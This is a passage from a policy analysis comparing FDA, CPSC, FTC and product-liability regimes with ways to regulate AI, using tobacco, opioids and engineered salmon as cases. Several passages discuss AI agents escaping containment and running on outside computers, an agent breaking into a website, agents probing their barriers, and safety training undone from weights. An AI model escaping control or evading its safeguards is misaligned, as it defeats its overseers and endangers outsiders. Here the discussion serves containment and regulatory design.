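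In an internal memo of July 2021, the FDA said its reviewers would probably reject a flavoured product unless it was supported by a randomised trial or a study that followed the same users over time. The next month, the agency replaced the memo with one that accepted other studies if they reliably compared how flavoured and tobacco-flavoured products changed smoking behaviour. A separate 2021 rule requires applicants to investigate and disclose health effects. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that rule in February 2026, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Fifth Circuit Affirms FDA’s Vape Rule* (2026).

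The Juul2 e-cigarette, which the FDA authorised in August 2026, is an example of a product whose evidence satisfied the agency. After six weeks, between 19.9% and 34.6% of people using the tobacco-flavoured pod had stopped smoking completely, compared with 28.4% to 49.3% of those using menthol (Tobacco Reporter, *FDA Authorizes Three Juul2 Products*, 2026). The FDA decided that this benefit outweighed menthol's potential appeal to young people. Six weeks is a short time to judge whether someone has given up cigarettes, so the agency was relying on a surrogate for the long-term benefit.

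For evidence about harm to non-users, the FDA relies on surveys, because it would be unethical to give mango-flavored vapes to a random sample of 15-year-old non-smokers to see how many got hooked. These surveys mostly describe whole categories of product. In the national youth survey, 27.5% of high-school students had used an e-cigarette in the past month in 2019, 7.8% in 2024 and 5.2% in 2025, according to Reason's *Marty Makary's Irrational Resistance to Flavored Nicotine Vapes Drove His FDA Resignation* (2026). These figures are good evidence that youth vaping fell, but much weaker evidence about how much of the fall the FDA caused or what any one brand contributed.

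Teenagers can also change brands. After the FDA cracked down on flavoured cartridges such as Juul's, many young users moved to disposable vapes in the same flavours, as the agency argued in *NicQuid v. Food & Drug Administration* (Fifth Circuit, 2026). Refusing one flavoured vape may therefore have almost no effect on the number of teenagers who vape, even though flavoured vapes as a category have a large effect. A regulator that reviews one product at a time needs to account for this, and the FDA did so by applying the same presumption to every flavoured product.

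### Millions of applications

The FDA extended the 2009 law to e-cigarettes in 2016, when they were already on sale across the country. It gave their makers until September 2020 to apply and received applications for more than 6 million products by the deadline. In 2020 and 2021 it received over 25 million applications for e-cigarettes and other tobacco products, compared with just over 1,000 in the previous two years, according to *Tobacco Products*, an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress.

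The definition of a product partly explains these numbers. Juul2 counted as three products: the device, the tobacco pod and the menthol pod. A company selling dozens of flavours in several nicotine strengths could easily file hundreds of applications.

By the end of 2025 the FDA had processed about 26.5 million tobacco applications, but almost 132,000 were still waiting, after an average of 1,266 days, according to Tobacco Reporter's *GAO Finds FDA Holding 130K Tobacco Applications to End 2025* (2026). Completed reviews had taken an average of 507 days, although the law sets a limit of 180. GAO also found that the FDA didn't collect the data it needed to monitor its own deadline for scientific review. Two Altria subsidiaries sued over the delays in September 2026.

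Meanwhile, many unauthorised products stayed on sale. In guidance from May 2026, the FDA said that these products are still illegal, but that it will generally give low priority to action against those whose applications have passed its first two checks (National Law Review, *FDA’s New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance*, 2026). To qualify, a flavoured vape's application must also contain the data for a public-health judgement. The policy is a sensible way to use a limited number of inspectors, but it weakens the idea of approval before sale.

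The agency's power to punish sellers has weakened too. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out a fine that the FDA had imposed on a retailer for selling unauthorised products. The court relied on the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees jury trials in many civil cases (Dickos, *Barn-Burned*, 2026). A law that let an AI regulator impose large fines through an internal procedure could face the same challenge.

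### What the courts allowed

The best-known dispute concerned sweet-flavoured liquids with names such as "Iced Pineapple Express". The FDA rejected them in 2021 for lack of strong evidence that they helped adults more than tobacco-flavoured liquids did. The makers said the agency's demands had departed from its own guidance, and the full Fifth Circuit agreed.

In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed most of that decision in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. The justices found the denials consistent enough with the FDA's earlier guidance on scientific studies, flavour comparisons and device types. They also accepted that the agency could develop its standard while deciding individual applications. But they sent back to the lower court the question of whether it mattered that the FDA had ignored the makers' marketing plans, and they did not decide whether other law required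 a formal rule.

The Fifth Circuit took up the second question in *NicQuid* in August 2026. Petitioners showed that the FDA had denied more than 1.2 million flavoured products and authorised only 45 e-cigarettes of any kind. The FDA said it had assessed each application individually. The court didn't believe that so many decisions could have been individual judgements. It held that the agency was applying a general rule and should therefore have published a proposal and invited comments first. The court told the FDA to reconsider the rule, adopt it properly or find another lawful procedure.

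One manufacturer says the FDA has since withdrawn denials covering 280 of its products because of this decision (Tobacco Reporter, *FDA Rescinds MDOs for 280 Charlie’s Holdings Products*, 2026). The products returned to the review queue and remain unauthorised. Other courts have continued to side with the agency. The Ninth Circuit upheld a denial nine days before *NicQuid* (Eslinger, *9th Circ. Backs FDA's Denial Of Fruit-, Candy-Flavored Vapes*, 2026), and the Fourth Circuit upheld another in a case reported on 30 November (Curley, *4th Circ. Won't Undo FDA Denial Of Flavored Vape Sales*, 2026). In September the FDA (2026) announced that it would consider replacing its application rules, citing the illicit market and the pace of new products.

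These disputes were about how the FDA had turned a broad standard into a specific demand for evidence, and the courts did not question Congress's power to make an agency consider non-users. The same problem would be difficult for an AI regulator because useful tests can go out of date in months. The regulator might lose in court if it changed its tests through decisions on individual models, but writing a full rule for each change would take too long to keep them current. Congress could reduce the problem by stating in the law how the regulator may update its tests.

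### Fruit flavours with an age lock

In May 2026 the FDA authorised its first fruit-flavoured vapes, from a small company, Glas. Buyers must prove their age with a government ID and pair the device with a phone, and the device stops working if it is separated from the phone. According to the FDA (2026), the company showed that most adults aged 21 and over could complete the process while younger people could not.

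The benefit to adults was less impressive. Smokers who tried the Glas products often switched, but those using mango and blueberry did not do significantly better than those using tobacco flavour. ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) reports that the agency waived the usual requirement for an added benefit because the lock made youth use unlikely. In the worked example's terms, Glas won approval by reducing *N* instead of increasing *S*. That argument is reasonable under the law, but the FDA published little explanation for it. Its six-page memo omitted the number of smokers the company had studied, while its 2025 memo for Juul's menthol products ran to more than 90 pages.

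The decision was also political. FDA scientists had approved several of the flavours in February, but a senior official under the commissioner, Marty Makary, blocked them. President Trump then pressed Makary to approve the fruit flavours, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in CBS News' *Marty Makary resigns as FDA commissioner after internal tensions*. Makary resigned a week after the authorisation. Weighing adults' health against teenagers' requires a lot of judgement, which makes the test vulnerable to political pressure.

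While the authorisation lasts, Glas has to aim its advertising at adults and report how well its measures are keeping young people away. The FDA can withdraw the authorisation if youth use rises notably.

### Opioids and the patient on the label

Under drug law, the FDA judges whether a medicine is safe and effective under the conditions of use on its proposed label, as *Product approval and public health at the US Food and Drug Administration* (2021) explains. For an opioid, that means use by a patient in pain who takes the pills as a doctor directs. The consumer group CSPI says in *FDA proposes using a public-health lens when considering new product approvals* that a narrow reading of the law lets the FDA ignore misuse of the drug and its diversion to people who have no prescription.

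The FDA approved OxyContin, a long-acting opioid, in 1995. Trials in patients could measure pain relief and common side effects, but not what happened when a patient's teenage son found the leftover tablets, or when someone who had become dependent lost the prescription and turned to heroin.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, recommended a broader approach in *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017). They said the FDA should consider effects on patients' households and communities, diversion of the drugs to illegal use, and the risk that people would move on to illicit opioids. The recommendation covered both new drugs and those already on the market.

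A month earlier, in June 2017, the FDA had already asked Endo Pharmaceuticals to withdraw a version of Opana ER, another long-acting opioid. Endo had made the tablets harder to crush, but some people had begun injecting the drug, and shared needles spread HIV and hepatitis C. The FDA had never before sought to remove an opioid from sale because of the public-health consequences of abuse, and Endo complied with the request.

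The FDA then put some of the broader approach into draft guidance. It issued one draft for opioids in 2019, and CSPI describes a later one for drugs in general, under which reviews of controlled substances would consider risks to people other than the patient. So despite its narrow wording, drug law largely leaves the FDA to decide whether to consider those risks, whereas tobacco law requires it to.

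Later research on OxyContin suggests why the National Academies wanted the FDA to look at illicit markets. In 2010, OxyContin's maker introduced a tablet that was harder to crush. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states and found that those where OxyContin misuse had been most common had the largest drop in misuse and the largest rise in heroin deaths. A regulator that tracked only OxyContin misuse would have counted the new tablet as a success. The tablet was introduced before the National Academies gave their advice in 2017, so the study supports that advice but doesn't show how well the FDA has followed it.

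### Applying the public-health test to AI

Legislators could copy the tobacco wording and require an AI regulator to consider both users and non-users. That would settle whose harm counts, a question drug law left partly open for opioids. But the regulator would still need to know how people behave.

A companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend, might attract both isolated adults who would otherwise talk to nobody and teenagers who would otherwise be with their friends. The adults correspond roughly to smokers who switch, and the teenagers to new tobacco users. The developer's records would show how long each person spent chatting, but not what they would have done instead, or what happened to the friends they stopped seeing. To find that out, a regulator would need regular surveys and studies comparing similar people with and without the chatbot, started early enough to record what their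 lives were like before it.

It would also need to be able to act on what it found. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers can add an age check or change the chatbot's behavior. A regulator could make permission depend on the results, as the FDA did with Glas. Neither option would work for a chatbot with open weights.

Tobacco is an unusually easy case for weighing harm to a whole population. People use cigarettes for one main purpose, and the FDA attributes one in five American deaths in the previous year to smoking. Researchers can compare chemicals in the bodies of smokers and vapers, and can express most of the result in years of life. A frontier model might help a hospital find software bugs while also making political propaganda cheaper, and those effects have no common unit. Even with tobacco's advantages, the FDA took years to make many of its decisions and is still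 in court over them.

This is a convincing objection to asking one agency for a single public-health verdict on a general-purpose model. It is less convincing for a companion chatbot aimed at teenagers, which has a fairly clear purpose and an identifiable group to study. The backlog may be less of a problem for AI because only a few companies train frontier models. That advantage would disappear if the law treated every update, or every application built on a model, as a separate product.

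## Genetically engineered salmon: drug law applied to something that can spread

A living thing can escape and breed, which makes it harder to recall than a medicine. When companies began to engineer organisms in the 1980s, the United States chose to have existing agencies review them under existing laws. The FDA therefore reviewed a fast-growing salmon as an animal drug.

### The choice made in 1986

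In 1984 the Reagan administration set up a working group to study whether laws written for products such as vaccines, pesticides and hybrid corn were also adequate for genetic engineering. The group concluded that they mostly were, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the resulting policy as the *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986). A product's use would determine its regulator. The FDA would regulate foods and drugs, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) microbial pesticides and many other microbes, and the Department of Agriculture plants, animals and the organisms that infect them. Where two agencies' responsibilities overlapped, the policy usually named one as the lead.

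The working group thought existing laws would protect the public sooner than new legislation could, and would give companies more certainty. It also thought no single statute could cover everything from bread to sewage treatment. Its members knew that released microbes might reproduce and become established, and they added requirements for some microbes under the existing statutes. For example, the EPA would review a microbe that combined genes from different genera, but would ask only for a report if the genes all came from one genus and none came from a pathogen.

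Fogleman objected in *Regulating Science* (1987) that these laws were meant for finished products, not research. Fogleman thought the most serious flaw was the assumption that outdoor experiments with the supposedly harmless microbes needed no detailed review.

The 1986 policy was also weak on engineered animals. It made the Agriculture Department the lead agency for them and involved the FDA only where food was concerned. But in January 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Genetically Engineered Salmon*, the FDA issued guidance treating the DNA inserted into an animal as a drug, while the Agriculture Department had still not made clear whether it would use its own powers. So it took more than 20 years to establish which agency would review an engineered fish.

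### How a gene became an animal drug

AquaBounty's AquAdvantage salmon carry a growth-hormone gene from the Chinook salmon and DNA from another fish, the ocean pout, that switches that gene on. They reach full size in roughly half the usual time. American law defines a drug to include any article, other than food, intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body. The inserted DNA makes the fish grow faster, so the FDA said it met the definition. A federal court agreed in *Institute for Fisheries Resources v. Hahn* (2019).

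This gave the FDA a precise thing to regulate, one piece of DNA at one place in the genome of one line of salmon. As with human medicines, the company, AquaBounty, had to prove its case. It had to describe the DNA and the line of fish, show that the fish were healthy and that the DNA stayed stable across generations, back up its claim of faster growth, and submit assessments of food safety and environmental risk. Food safety was fairly easy to assess because the FDA could compare the flesh with that of ordinary salmon.

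The FDA approved the salmon in November 2015, almost 20 years after AquaBounty began the application process and about six years after it submitted the last required study in 2009. The Congressional Research Service notes that some supporters blamed political interference for the delay. Congress then used a budget provision, described by Scientific American, to order the FDA to keep the fish off the market until the agency had a way to tell shoppers what they were buying. The FDA lifted the resulting import ban in March 2019.

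### Containment as a condition of approval

The FDA approved the salmon only for particular facilities and procedures. Under the FDA's *AquAdvantage Salmon Approval Letter and Appendix* (2015), AquaBounty could produce eggs at one site on Prince Edward Island in Canada and raise the fish at one site in Panama. It had to use tanks on land, not net pens in the ocean. FDA staff could inspect both sites, and the company had to tell the agency within 24 hours if fish were likely to have reached open water. If the company broke these conditions, the drug would be legally unsafe and the fish illegal to sell.

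The fish also had biological barriers to breeding. All those raised for food were female, and the company put the fertilised eggs under high pressure so that they kept a third set of chromosomes, which makes salmon sterile. The process is imperfect, so the company had to test samples from each batch and destroy the batch unless it could show that at least 95% of the eggs had the third set. In a batch of 100,000 eggs, up to 5,000 could therefore still be fertile.

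These barriers were largely independent. A torn drain screen would not affect whether the fish were sterile, and neither a torn screen nor a fertile fish would make the rivers near the Canadian site more suitable for Atlantic salmon, which had failed to settle there despite repeated stocking.

To produce eggs, AquaBounty had to keep fertile breeding stock in Canada, which it never intended to sell. The FDA's *Finding of No Significant Impact* (2015) identified the escape of these fish as the greatest potential risk to the American environment, a risk that a review of only the product on sale would have missed.

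Written conditions do not guarantee good practice. Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against the salmon, told regulators that the Panama site had lost fish in a weather-related accident and that Panama had fined the company $9,500 for environmental violations. These claims come from an opponent, but they are a reason for regulators to inspect sites rather than rely on the company's description.

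### What the court found missing

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. The FDA wrote a short assessment and concluded it did not need a full impact statement. Environmental and fishing groups sued, and Judge Vince Chhabria ruled largely for them on this point in *Institute for Fisheries Resources v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2020).

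The FDA had defined risk as the product of two probabilities:

risk = P(exposure) × P(harm, given exposure)

Exposure meant that engineered salmon would escape, survive, meet wild salmon and establish a lasting population. The judge found that the FDA had carefully shown this to be very unlikely. But the agency had hardly examined how such a population would affect wild salmon, so the second probability remained unknown.

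The FDA had reasoned that if exposure is negligible, overall risk is negligible too, however likely harm would be after exposure. The arithmetic is right, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but the formula leaves out the size of the harm, which has no such limit. A one-in-a-million chance of losing the last wild population of a species might justify another screen on the drain, even though the same chance of losing ten fish would not.

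Judge Chhabria was more concerned about growth in production. Suppose, using an invented number, that each farm has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of founding a wild population. One farm operating for ten years has about a 0.1% chance, but 50 farms operating for 40 years have about an 18% chance overall. The FDA had already approved a farm in Indiana by relying heavily on its first assessment, so it might never have returned to a question it skipped at the start. AquaBounty later began building a farm in Ohio for 10,000 tonnes of fish a year, about 100 times the output originally planned.

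The FDA also argued that "safe" covered only the treated animal, the person giving the drug and people who ate the animal. On that reading, it had to publish the environmental risks and then ignore them when deciding whether to approve the drug. The judge rejected this. He wrote that the FDA could surely refuse to approve an animal drug whose factory would poison the neighbours' water. The law refers to the health of "man or animal", which includes wild salmon.

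The FDA nevertheless won on whether its finding of safety was lawful, because drug law requires manufacturers to keep a drug pure. Interbreeding with wild fish would leave the inserted DNA in uncontrolled conditions, so the FDA could justify its containment rules, oddly, as protecting the engineered salmon from the wild ones. The same tanks and screens also protected the wild fish.

The case also exposed a gap between agencies. The two federal wildlife agencies first urged the FDA to consult them formally about endangered salmon in the Gulf of Maine. The FDA agreed that the project might affect those fish, but one of the wildlife agencies then pressed it to change its finding to "no effect", which required no formal consultation. The judge ordered the FDA to reconsider this as well. Lawyers at the firm Wiley wrote in *Genetic Engineering and the Endangered Species Act* that the ruling raised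 doubts about whether the FDA could handle such duties by itself.

Even so, the judge left the approval in force. The containment rules kept the short-term danger low, and the FDA could analyse any new farm before approving it. Cancelling the approval would presumably have meant destroying the existing fish, even though the agency had a real chance of correcting its mistakes.

### After the ruling

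The FDA appealed, as Daily Intake's *FDA Appeals Order Rejecting GE Salmon Approval* (2021) reported, but it also carried out the missing analysis. This time it assumed that the salmon had reached American waters and assessed how likely and how severe the resulting harms would be. Its *Amended Environmental Assessment for Production of AquAdvantage Salmon* (2024), published almost four years after the ruling, again found no significant impact. NEPA can require an agency to examine a danger, but it does not dictate the agency's decision.

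By then the business was failing. AquaBounty had never made a profit (Clark, 2025, *The One That Got Away*). It sold its Indiana farm in July 2024, announced that December that it would stop farming fish, and sold its Canadian farms and salmon patents to Cooke Aquaculture in March 2025. Cooke says it has no plans to farm engineered fish (Fish Farming Expert, *Cooke buys AquaBounty Canada for hatchery facilities*). A lawyer for the plaintiffs said the closure proved that the fish could not both obey environmental law and succeed commercially (Agri-Pulse, *GE salmon company AquaBounty shuts down operations*). That seems too strong, because the approval was never withdrawn. AquaBounty's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) instead attributes the closure to the rising cost of the Ohio farm, which made it harder to borrow money, though two decades of review probably hurt the company too.

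A similar lawsuit would be harder to win today. Congress amended NEPA in 2023 to focus on "reasonably foreseeable" effects and put deadlines and page limits on reviews. In 2025 the White House withdrew the government-wide rules that Judge Chhabria had relied on, including one under which agencies were to consider whether a decision would set a precedent for later ones. The same year, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about the scope of a review, and held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects. The ruling greatly weakens the argument about future farms. The complaint that the FDA skipped a step in its own method might survive, and the duty to protect endangered species comes from a different law.

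NEPA would be a poor tool for AI because it requires agencies to consider social and economic effects only when a decision also significantly affects the physical environment. A NEPA review might cover a data centre's water use but would probably not cover a cyberattack. A duty to study the consequences of an AI system's escape would have to be part of an AI law.

### Containing an AI model

An AI regulator could still copy the structure of the salmon approval by approving a model together with the places where it may run and the security around it. The developer would have to report a suspected theft or escape within 24 hours and get new permission before moving the model to a less secure site. Publishing the weights would be like raising the fish in an ocean net pen. The conditions would also cover models the company keeps for itself, which may have fewer safeguards than the version it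 sells, much as the FDA's conditions covered the fertile breeding stock.

The regulator could also require the analysis that was missing in the salmon case. Even a developer confident in its security would have to assume that a thief had copied the model, or that an agent was running on outside computers, as happened in July 2026. It would then have to work out whether anyone could find the copies and shut them down, and what the model could do in the meantime. The answers would be uncertain, but they would help the regulator decide how strong the containment needed to be. An escape that the developer could reverse in an afternoon calls for much less protection than an equally likely escape that is permanent.

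The biggest difference is that AquaBounty's salmon were dead when they left the farm. Customers wanted only the meat, so the company could keep every live fish behind screens without making the product less useful. An AI agent is useful largely because it can reach people, websites and other software, so strict containment suits a model during development and testing much better than one in general use.

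AI also lacks a good equivalent of sterility. The closest is training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training cheaply. Digital barriers are also less independent than a drain screen and a cold river, because one stolen administrator password might get a thief past several of them. Unlike salmon, a capable AI agent might also look for weaknesses in its barriers, as human attackers already do.

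An AI model is in one respect easier to contain than escaped salmon, which need only suitable water to multiply, because a copied model does nothing until a person or another program runs it. Running a large model takes expensive hardware that authorities can look for, at least until equally capable models become cheap to run.

### Dividing AI among existing agencies

The arguments for the 1986 approach also apply to many uses of AI. The FDA already knows how to judge software that reads brain scans, and bank regulators understand lending. These agencies could act under current law while Congress debated a new one, and could treat an AI product like any other product that does the same job. The 1986 approach did not delay every engineered product, since engineered corn and soybeans were widely grown in the United States long before the FDA approved the salmon.

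The salmon's history weakens the argument that existing laws are quick to use, because that is true only when the product fits them. Otherwise, officials and judges can spend years on questions such as whether a gene is a drug, and the agency that ends up in charge may lack the expertise that matters most. FDA scientists could judge whether the salmon was safe to eat, but other agencies held much of the government's knowledge of wild salmon.

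A frontier model raises this problem before anyone has chosen a use for it. Under the 1986 method, an unreleased general-purpose model would have no obvious regulator, and Fogleman's complaint about research would apply to it more strongly than it did to microbes. Congress could fill that gap without creating a new agency. It could name one existing agency as the lead for the models themselves, require that agency to consult the others, and state that harm to outsiders counts when that agency decides whether a model is safe.

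## Consumer product safety, consumer protection and product liability

Jay Clayton, who leads the White House AI task force, said in effect that consumer-protection and product-liability law already deal with the harm AI models do, according to Asianet Newsable's account of his CNBC interview on 30 September 2026. If that is right, Congress would not need to name a lead agency for the models.

Some of the industry's harshest critics also want to rely on existing law. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, wants officials to enforce existing laws against dangerous AI products, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). The law professor Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies want their own regulator and a federal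 override of state laws partly to escape the rules that apply to everyone else.

The claim is fairly strong for an injured user who has kept the chat records, but much weaker for small harms to millions of people or for a catastrophe.

### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most American household goods. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018) explains that Congress created the commission in 1972 to protect the public from "unreasonable risks of injury", and that it acts mainly after products have gone on sale. A company can start selling a new toaster without the commission's approval. Makers of children's products must have an accredited laboratory test them before they go on sale, but the commission does not approve these products either.

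The Consumer Product Safety Commission's main power is over products already in people's homes. If a company learns of a defect that could seriously hurt someone, it must report the defect to the commission within 24 hours. After a hearing, the commission can order the company to stop selling the product and to repair it, replace it or refund the price, though most companies agree to a recall without an order.

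The commission can also write binding safety standards, but under *15 U.S.C. § 2056* it must rely on a voluntary standard instead if following that standard would adequately reduce the risk and most companies are likely to comply. Private industry drafts most voluntary standards. If the same rule applied to frontier AI, and the leading developers agreed on a testing standard and mostly followed it, a regulator could write a stricter one only by showing that theirs left too much risk.

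To decide whether a risk is unreasonable, the Consumer Product Safety Commission weighs the severity and likelihood of injury against what a rule would cost manufacturers and buyers. This can take years even for a simple product. Small, powerful magnets sold as desk toys can tear a child's intestines if the child swallows several. The commission effectively banned them in 2014, relying on estimates of emergency-room visits. A federal appeals court threw out the rule in 2016 because the commission had not adequately explained how many injuries the magnets caused or how useful they were to buyers, and the commission issued a new rule in 2022. An AI regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe that has not yet happened would have no injury data to use in this kind of analysis.

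The commission is also small. It oversees about 15,000 categories of product, and its full-time staff has fallen from 546 in 2024 to an estimated 459, according to Scripps News' *Consumer Reports sounds alarm over federal product safety watchdog*. Its last full appropriation, for 2024, was about $151 million (Mondaq's *CPSC notification requirements, recalls and recent enforcement actions*), and it has asked for $135 million for 2027 (Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million*, 2026). The administration also wants to move its work into the health department, which the Consumer Federation of America opposes (*Consumer Product Safety Commission*). The CPSC's spokesman told Scripps that the agency had issued more recalls and warnings than ever. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Consumer Reports' complaint that some safety rules have stalled or disappeared.

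### Whether software alone is covered

USLegal's *Consumer Product Law and Legal Definition* quotes the law as defining a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof" that a company makes or distributes for consumers to buy or use. The definition does not mention software. The program that steers a robot lawnmower is easy to treat as a component part. A chatbot is harder to fit into the definition, because the commission would have to argue that a service running on a company's own computers is an "article". Being free would not exclude a chatbot, since the definition includes things distributed for personal use without a sale.

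Even if that argument succeeded, the law would still exclude much of frontier AI. The definition excludes articles that companies do not customarily supply to consumers, which probably rules out business tools and unreleased prototypes such as the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The law also defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, physical injury or illness. That might cover a chatbot that encouraged self-harm, but it would not cover one that stole data or put people out of work.

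Congress could settle whether the Consumer Product Safety Commission has authority over software by adding the words "or software" to the statutory definition of a consumer product. It would be much harder to give the commission, whose expertise is in products such as cribs and batteries, the staff to test a frontier model.

### Commissioners the president can fire

Congress tried to make the CPSC independent. Its commissioners serve seven-year terms, and under the statute the president may remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance.

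In May 2025 the three Democratic commissioners voted to keep staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting group, out of the agency's headquarters. They received emails firing them later that day, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). A federal judge reinstated them, but the Supreme Court suspended that order in July 2025. The Fourth Circuit upheld the firings on 22 September 2026 (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members*, 2026), and the judge closed the case on 30 November.

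By then the commission had gone through a period without a quorum, which it regained on 8 September (CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*, 2026). Without a quorum, it could not advance rules, vote on enforcement actions or issue guidance (Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Nominates Peter Feldman To Serve As CPSC Chairman And Commissioner*, 2026).

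A ruling about the FTC decided the commissioners' fate. Trump had fired two of the FTC's Democratic members without alleging misconduct, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held six to three that he could. It reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to him and he must be able to fire them. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had supported independent commissions.

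According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court treated powers such as issuing binding rules, deciding cases inside the agency and suing in federal court as executive. An agency that could block an AI model would almost certainly be exercising executive power. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court also let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from removal without cause because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency could not claim.

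A president who wanted to stay ahead of China could therefore fire an AI regulator for holding back an American model. The majority answers that voters can hold a president responsible but do not elect commissioners. The FDA also shows that an agency can do serious work without this kind of independence, although the dispute over fruit-flavoured vapes shows how political pressure can affect it.

Congress can still limit presidential control by requiring Senate confirmation, a quorum, or a majority large enough to need at least one vote from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could slow an agency down or stop it from acting. A deadlocked AI commission would block every release if developers needed its permission, but it would let every model through if developers could go ahead once a deadline passed, as under Gottheimer's bill.

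A body that only tested models and published the results might be able to have leaders protected from removal, because the Court left room for such protection at agencies that exercise no executive power. But the body would have no veto, and Carpenter and Ezell's work on drug approval suggests that companies produce better evidence for a regulator that can refuse approval.

### The FTC investigation

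The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Deception is usually easier to prove. If a developer advertises that its agents cannot leave their test environment and one does, the FTC can compare the advertisement with the facts without deciding how safe an AI agent should be. But a company can protect itself by promising very little.

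The FTC's unfairness authority covers more of the harms that product-safety agencies tend to miss. Under a policy statement the FTC adopted in 1980, an injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to a large number of people. This lets the agency add up losses that no single victim would sue over. Under the same statement, emotional harm will not ordinarily be enough, so the FTC would have difficulty acting against gradual changes in what people believe.

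The FTC can sometimes act against a company when the victims are not its customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a company's website let people create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account, and fraudsters used it to take money from strangers. The Ninth Circuit held that the company's own conduct was unfair. The FTC could make a similar argument against a developer whose AI agent broke into a stranger's website, though the case would be new because no human fraudster was involved.

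In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer. It sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands ran to 50 pages and also covered marketing materials. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies it did not name (Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*).

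The FTC's investigative powers are useful because the company holds much of the evidence about an escaped agent. Using them does not establish that anyone broke the law, and the FTC's power to penalize is weaker. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It must first obtain an order, then seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was for violating an earlier order. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also ended the main way the FTC had recovered money for consumers.

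A successful AI case might therefore lead first to a settlement requiring better security and outside audits. Such requirements often last 20 years, and they could be valuable because they would apply to models the company had not yet built. But they would bind only that company, and only after something had gone wrong.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House task force, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The president cannot fire state officials, so they are less exposed to White House pressure. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws just before the FTC's subpoenas became public.

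### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer over a defective design, a production fault or a missing warning, in some cases without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It traditionally applies to physical goods. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by two people who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick mushrooms and needed liver transplants after eating them. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that faulty software might be one. In 2020 another appeals court ruled that an algorithm that helped judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product.

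The leading chatbot case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of effective age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

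This distinction works well for a missing age check. It is harder to apply when a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe, because the dangerous words express an idea, like those in the encyclopedia, but come from a system that the company designed and trained. The companies in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question in that case.

AI developers seem to lack one defence that protected social media companies. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, explain that Section 230, a 1996 law, shields websites from liability for what their users post. Most experts think it doesn't cover text that a company's own model helps to produce. Courts have also begun to let plaintiffs get around Section 230 by suing social media companies over addictive designs.

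Legislators could remove the uncertainty. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. Several senators have since called for criminal as well as civil liability (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). The European Union has already adopted a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026.

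Even if a court treats a model as a product, a plaintiff who claims a design defect must show, in many American states, that the company could reasonably have used a safer design. For a companion chatbot, the safer design might include an age lock or a rule that ends conversations about suicide. For a frontier model with a dangerous ability that nobody knows how to remove, the only safer design might be a less capable model, and a jury would have to decide whether that was a reasonable alternative.

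### Where lawsuits fail

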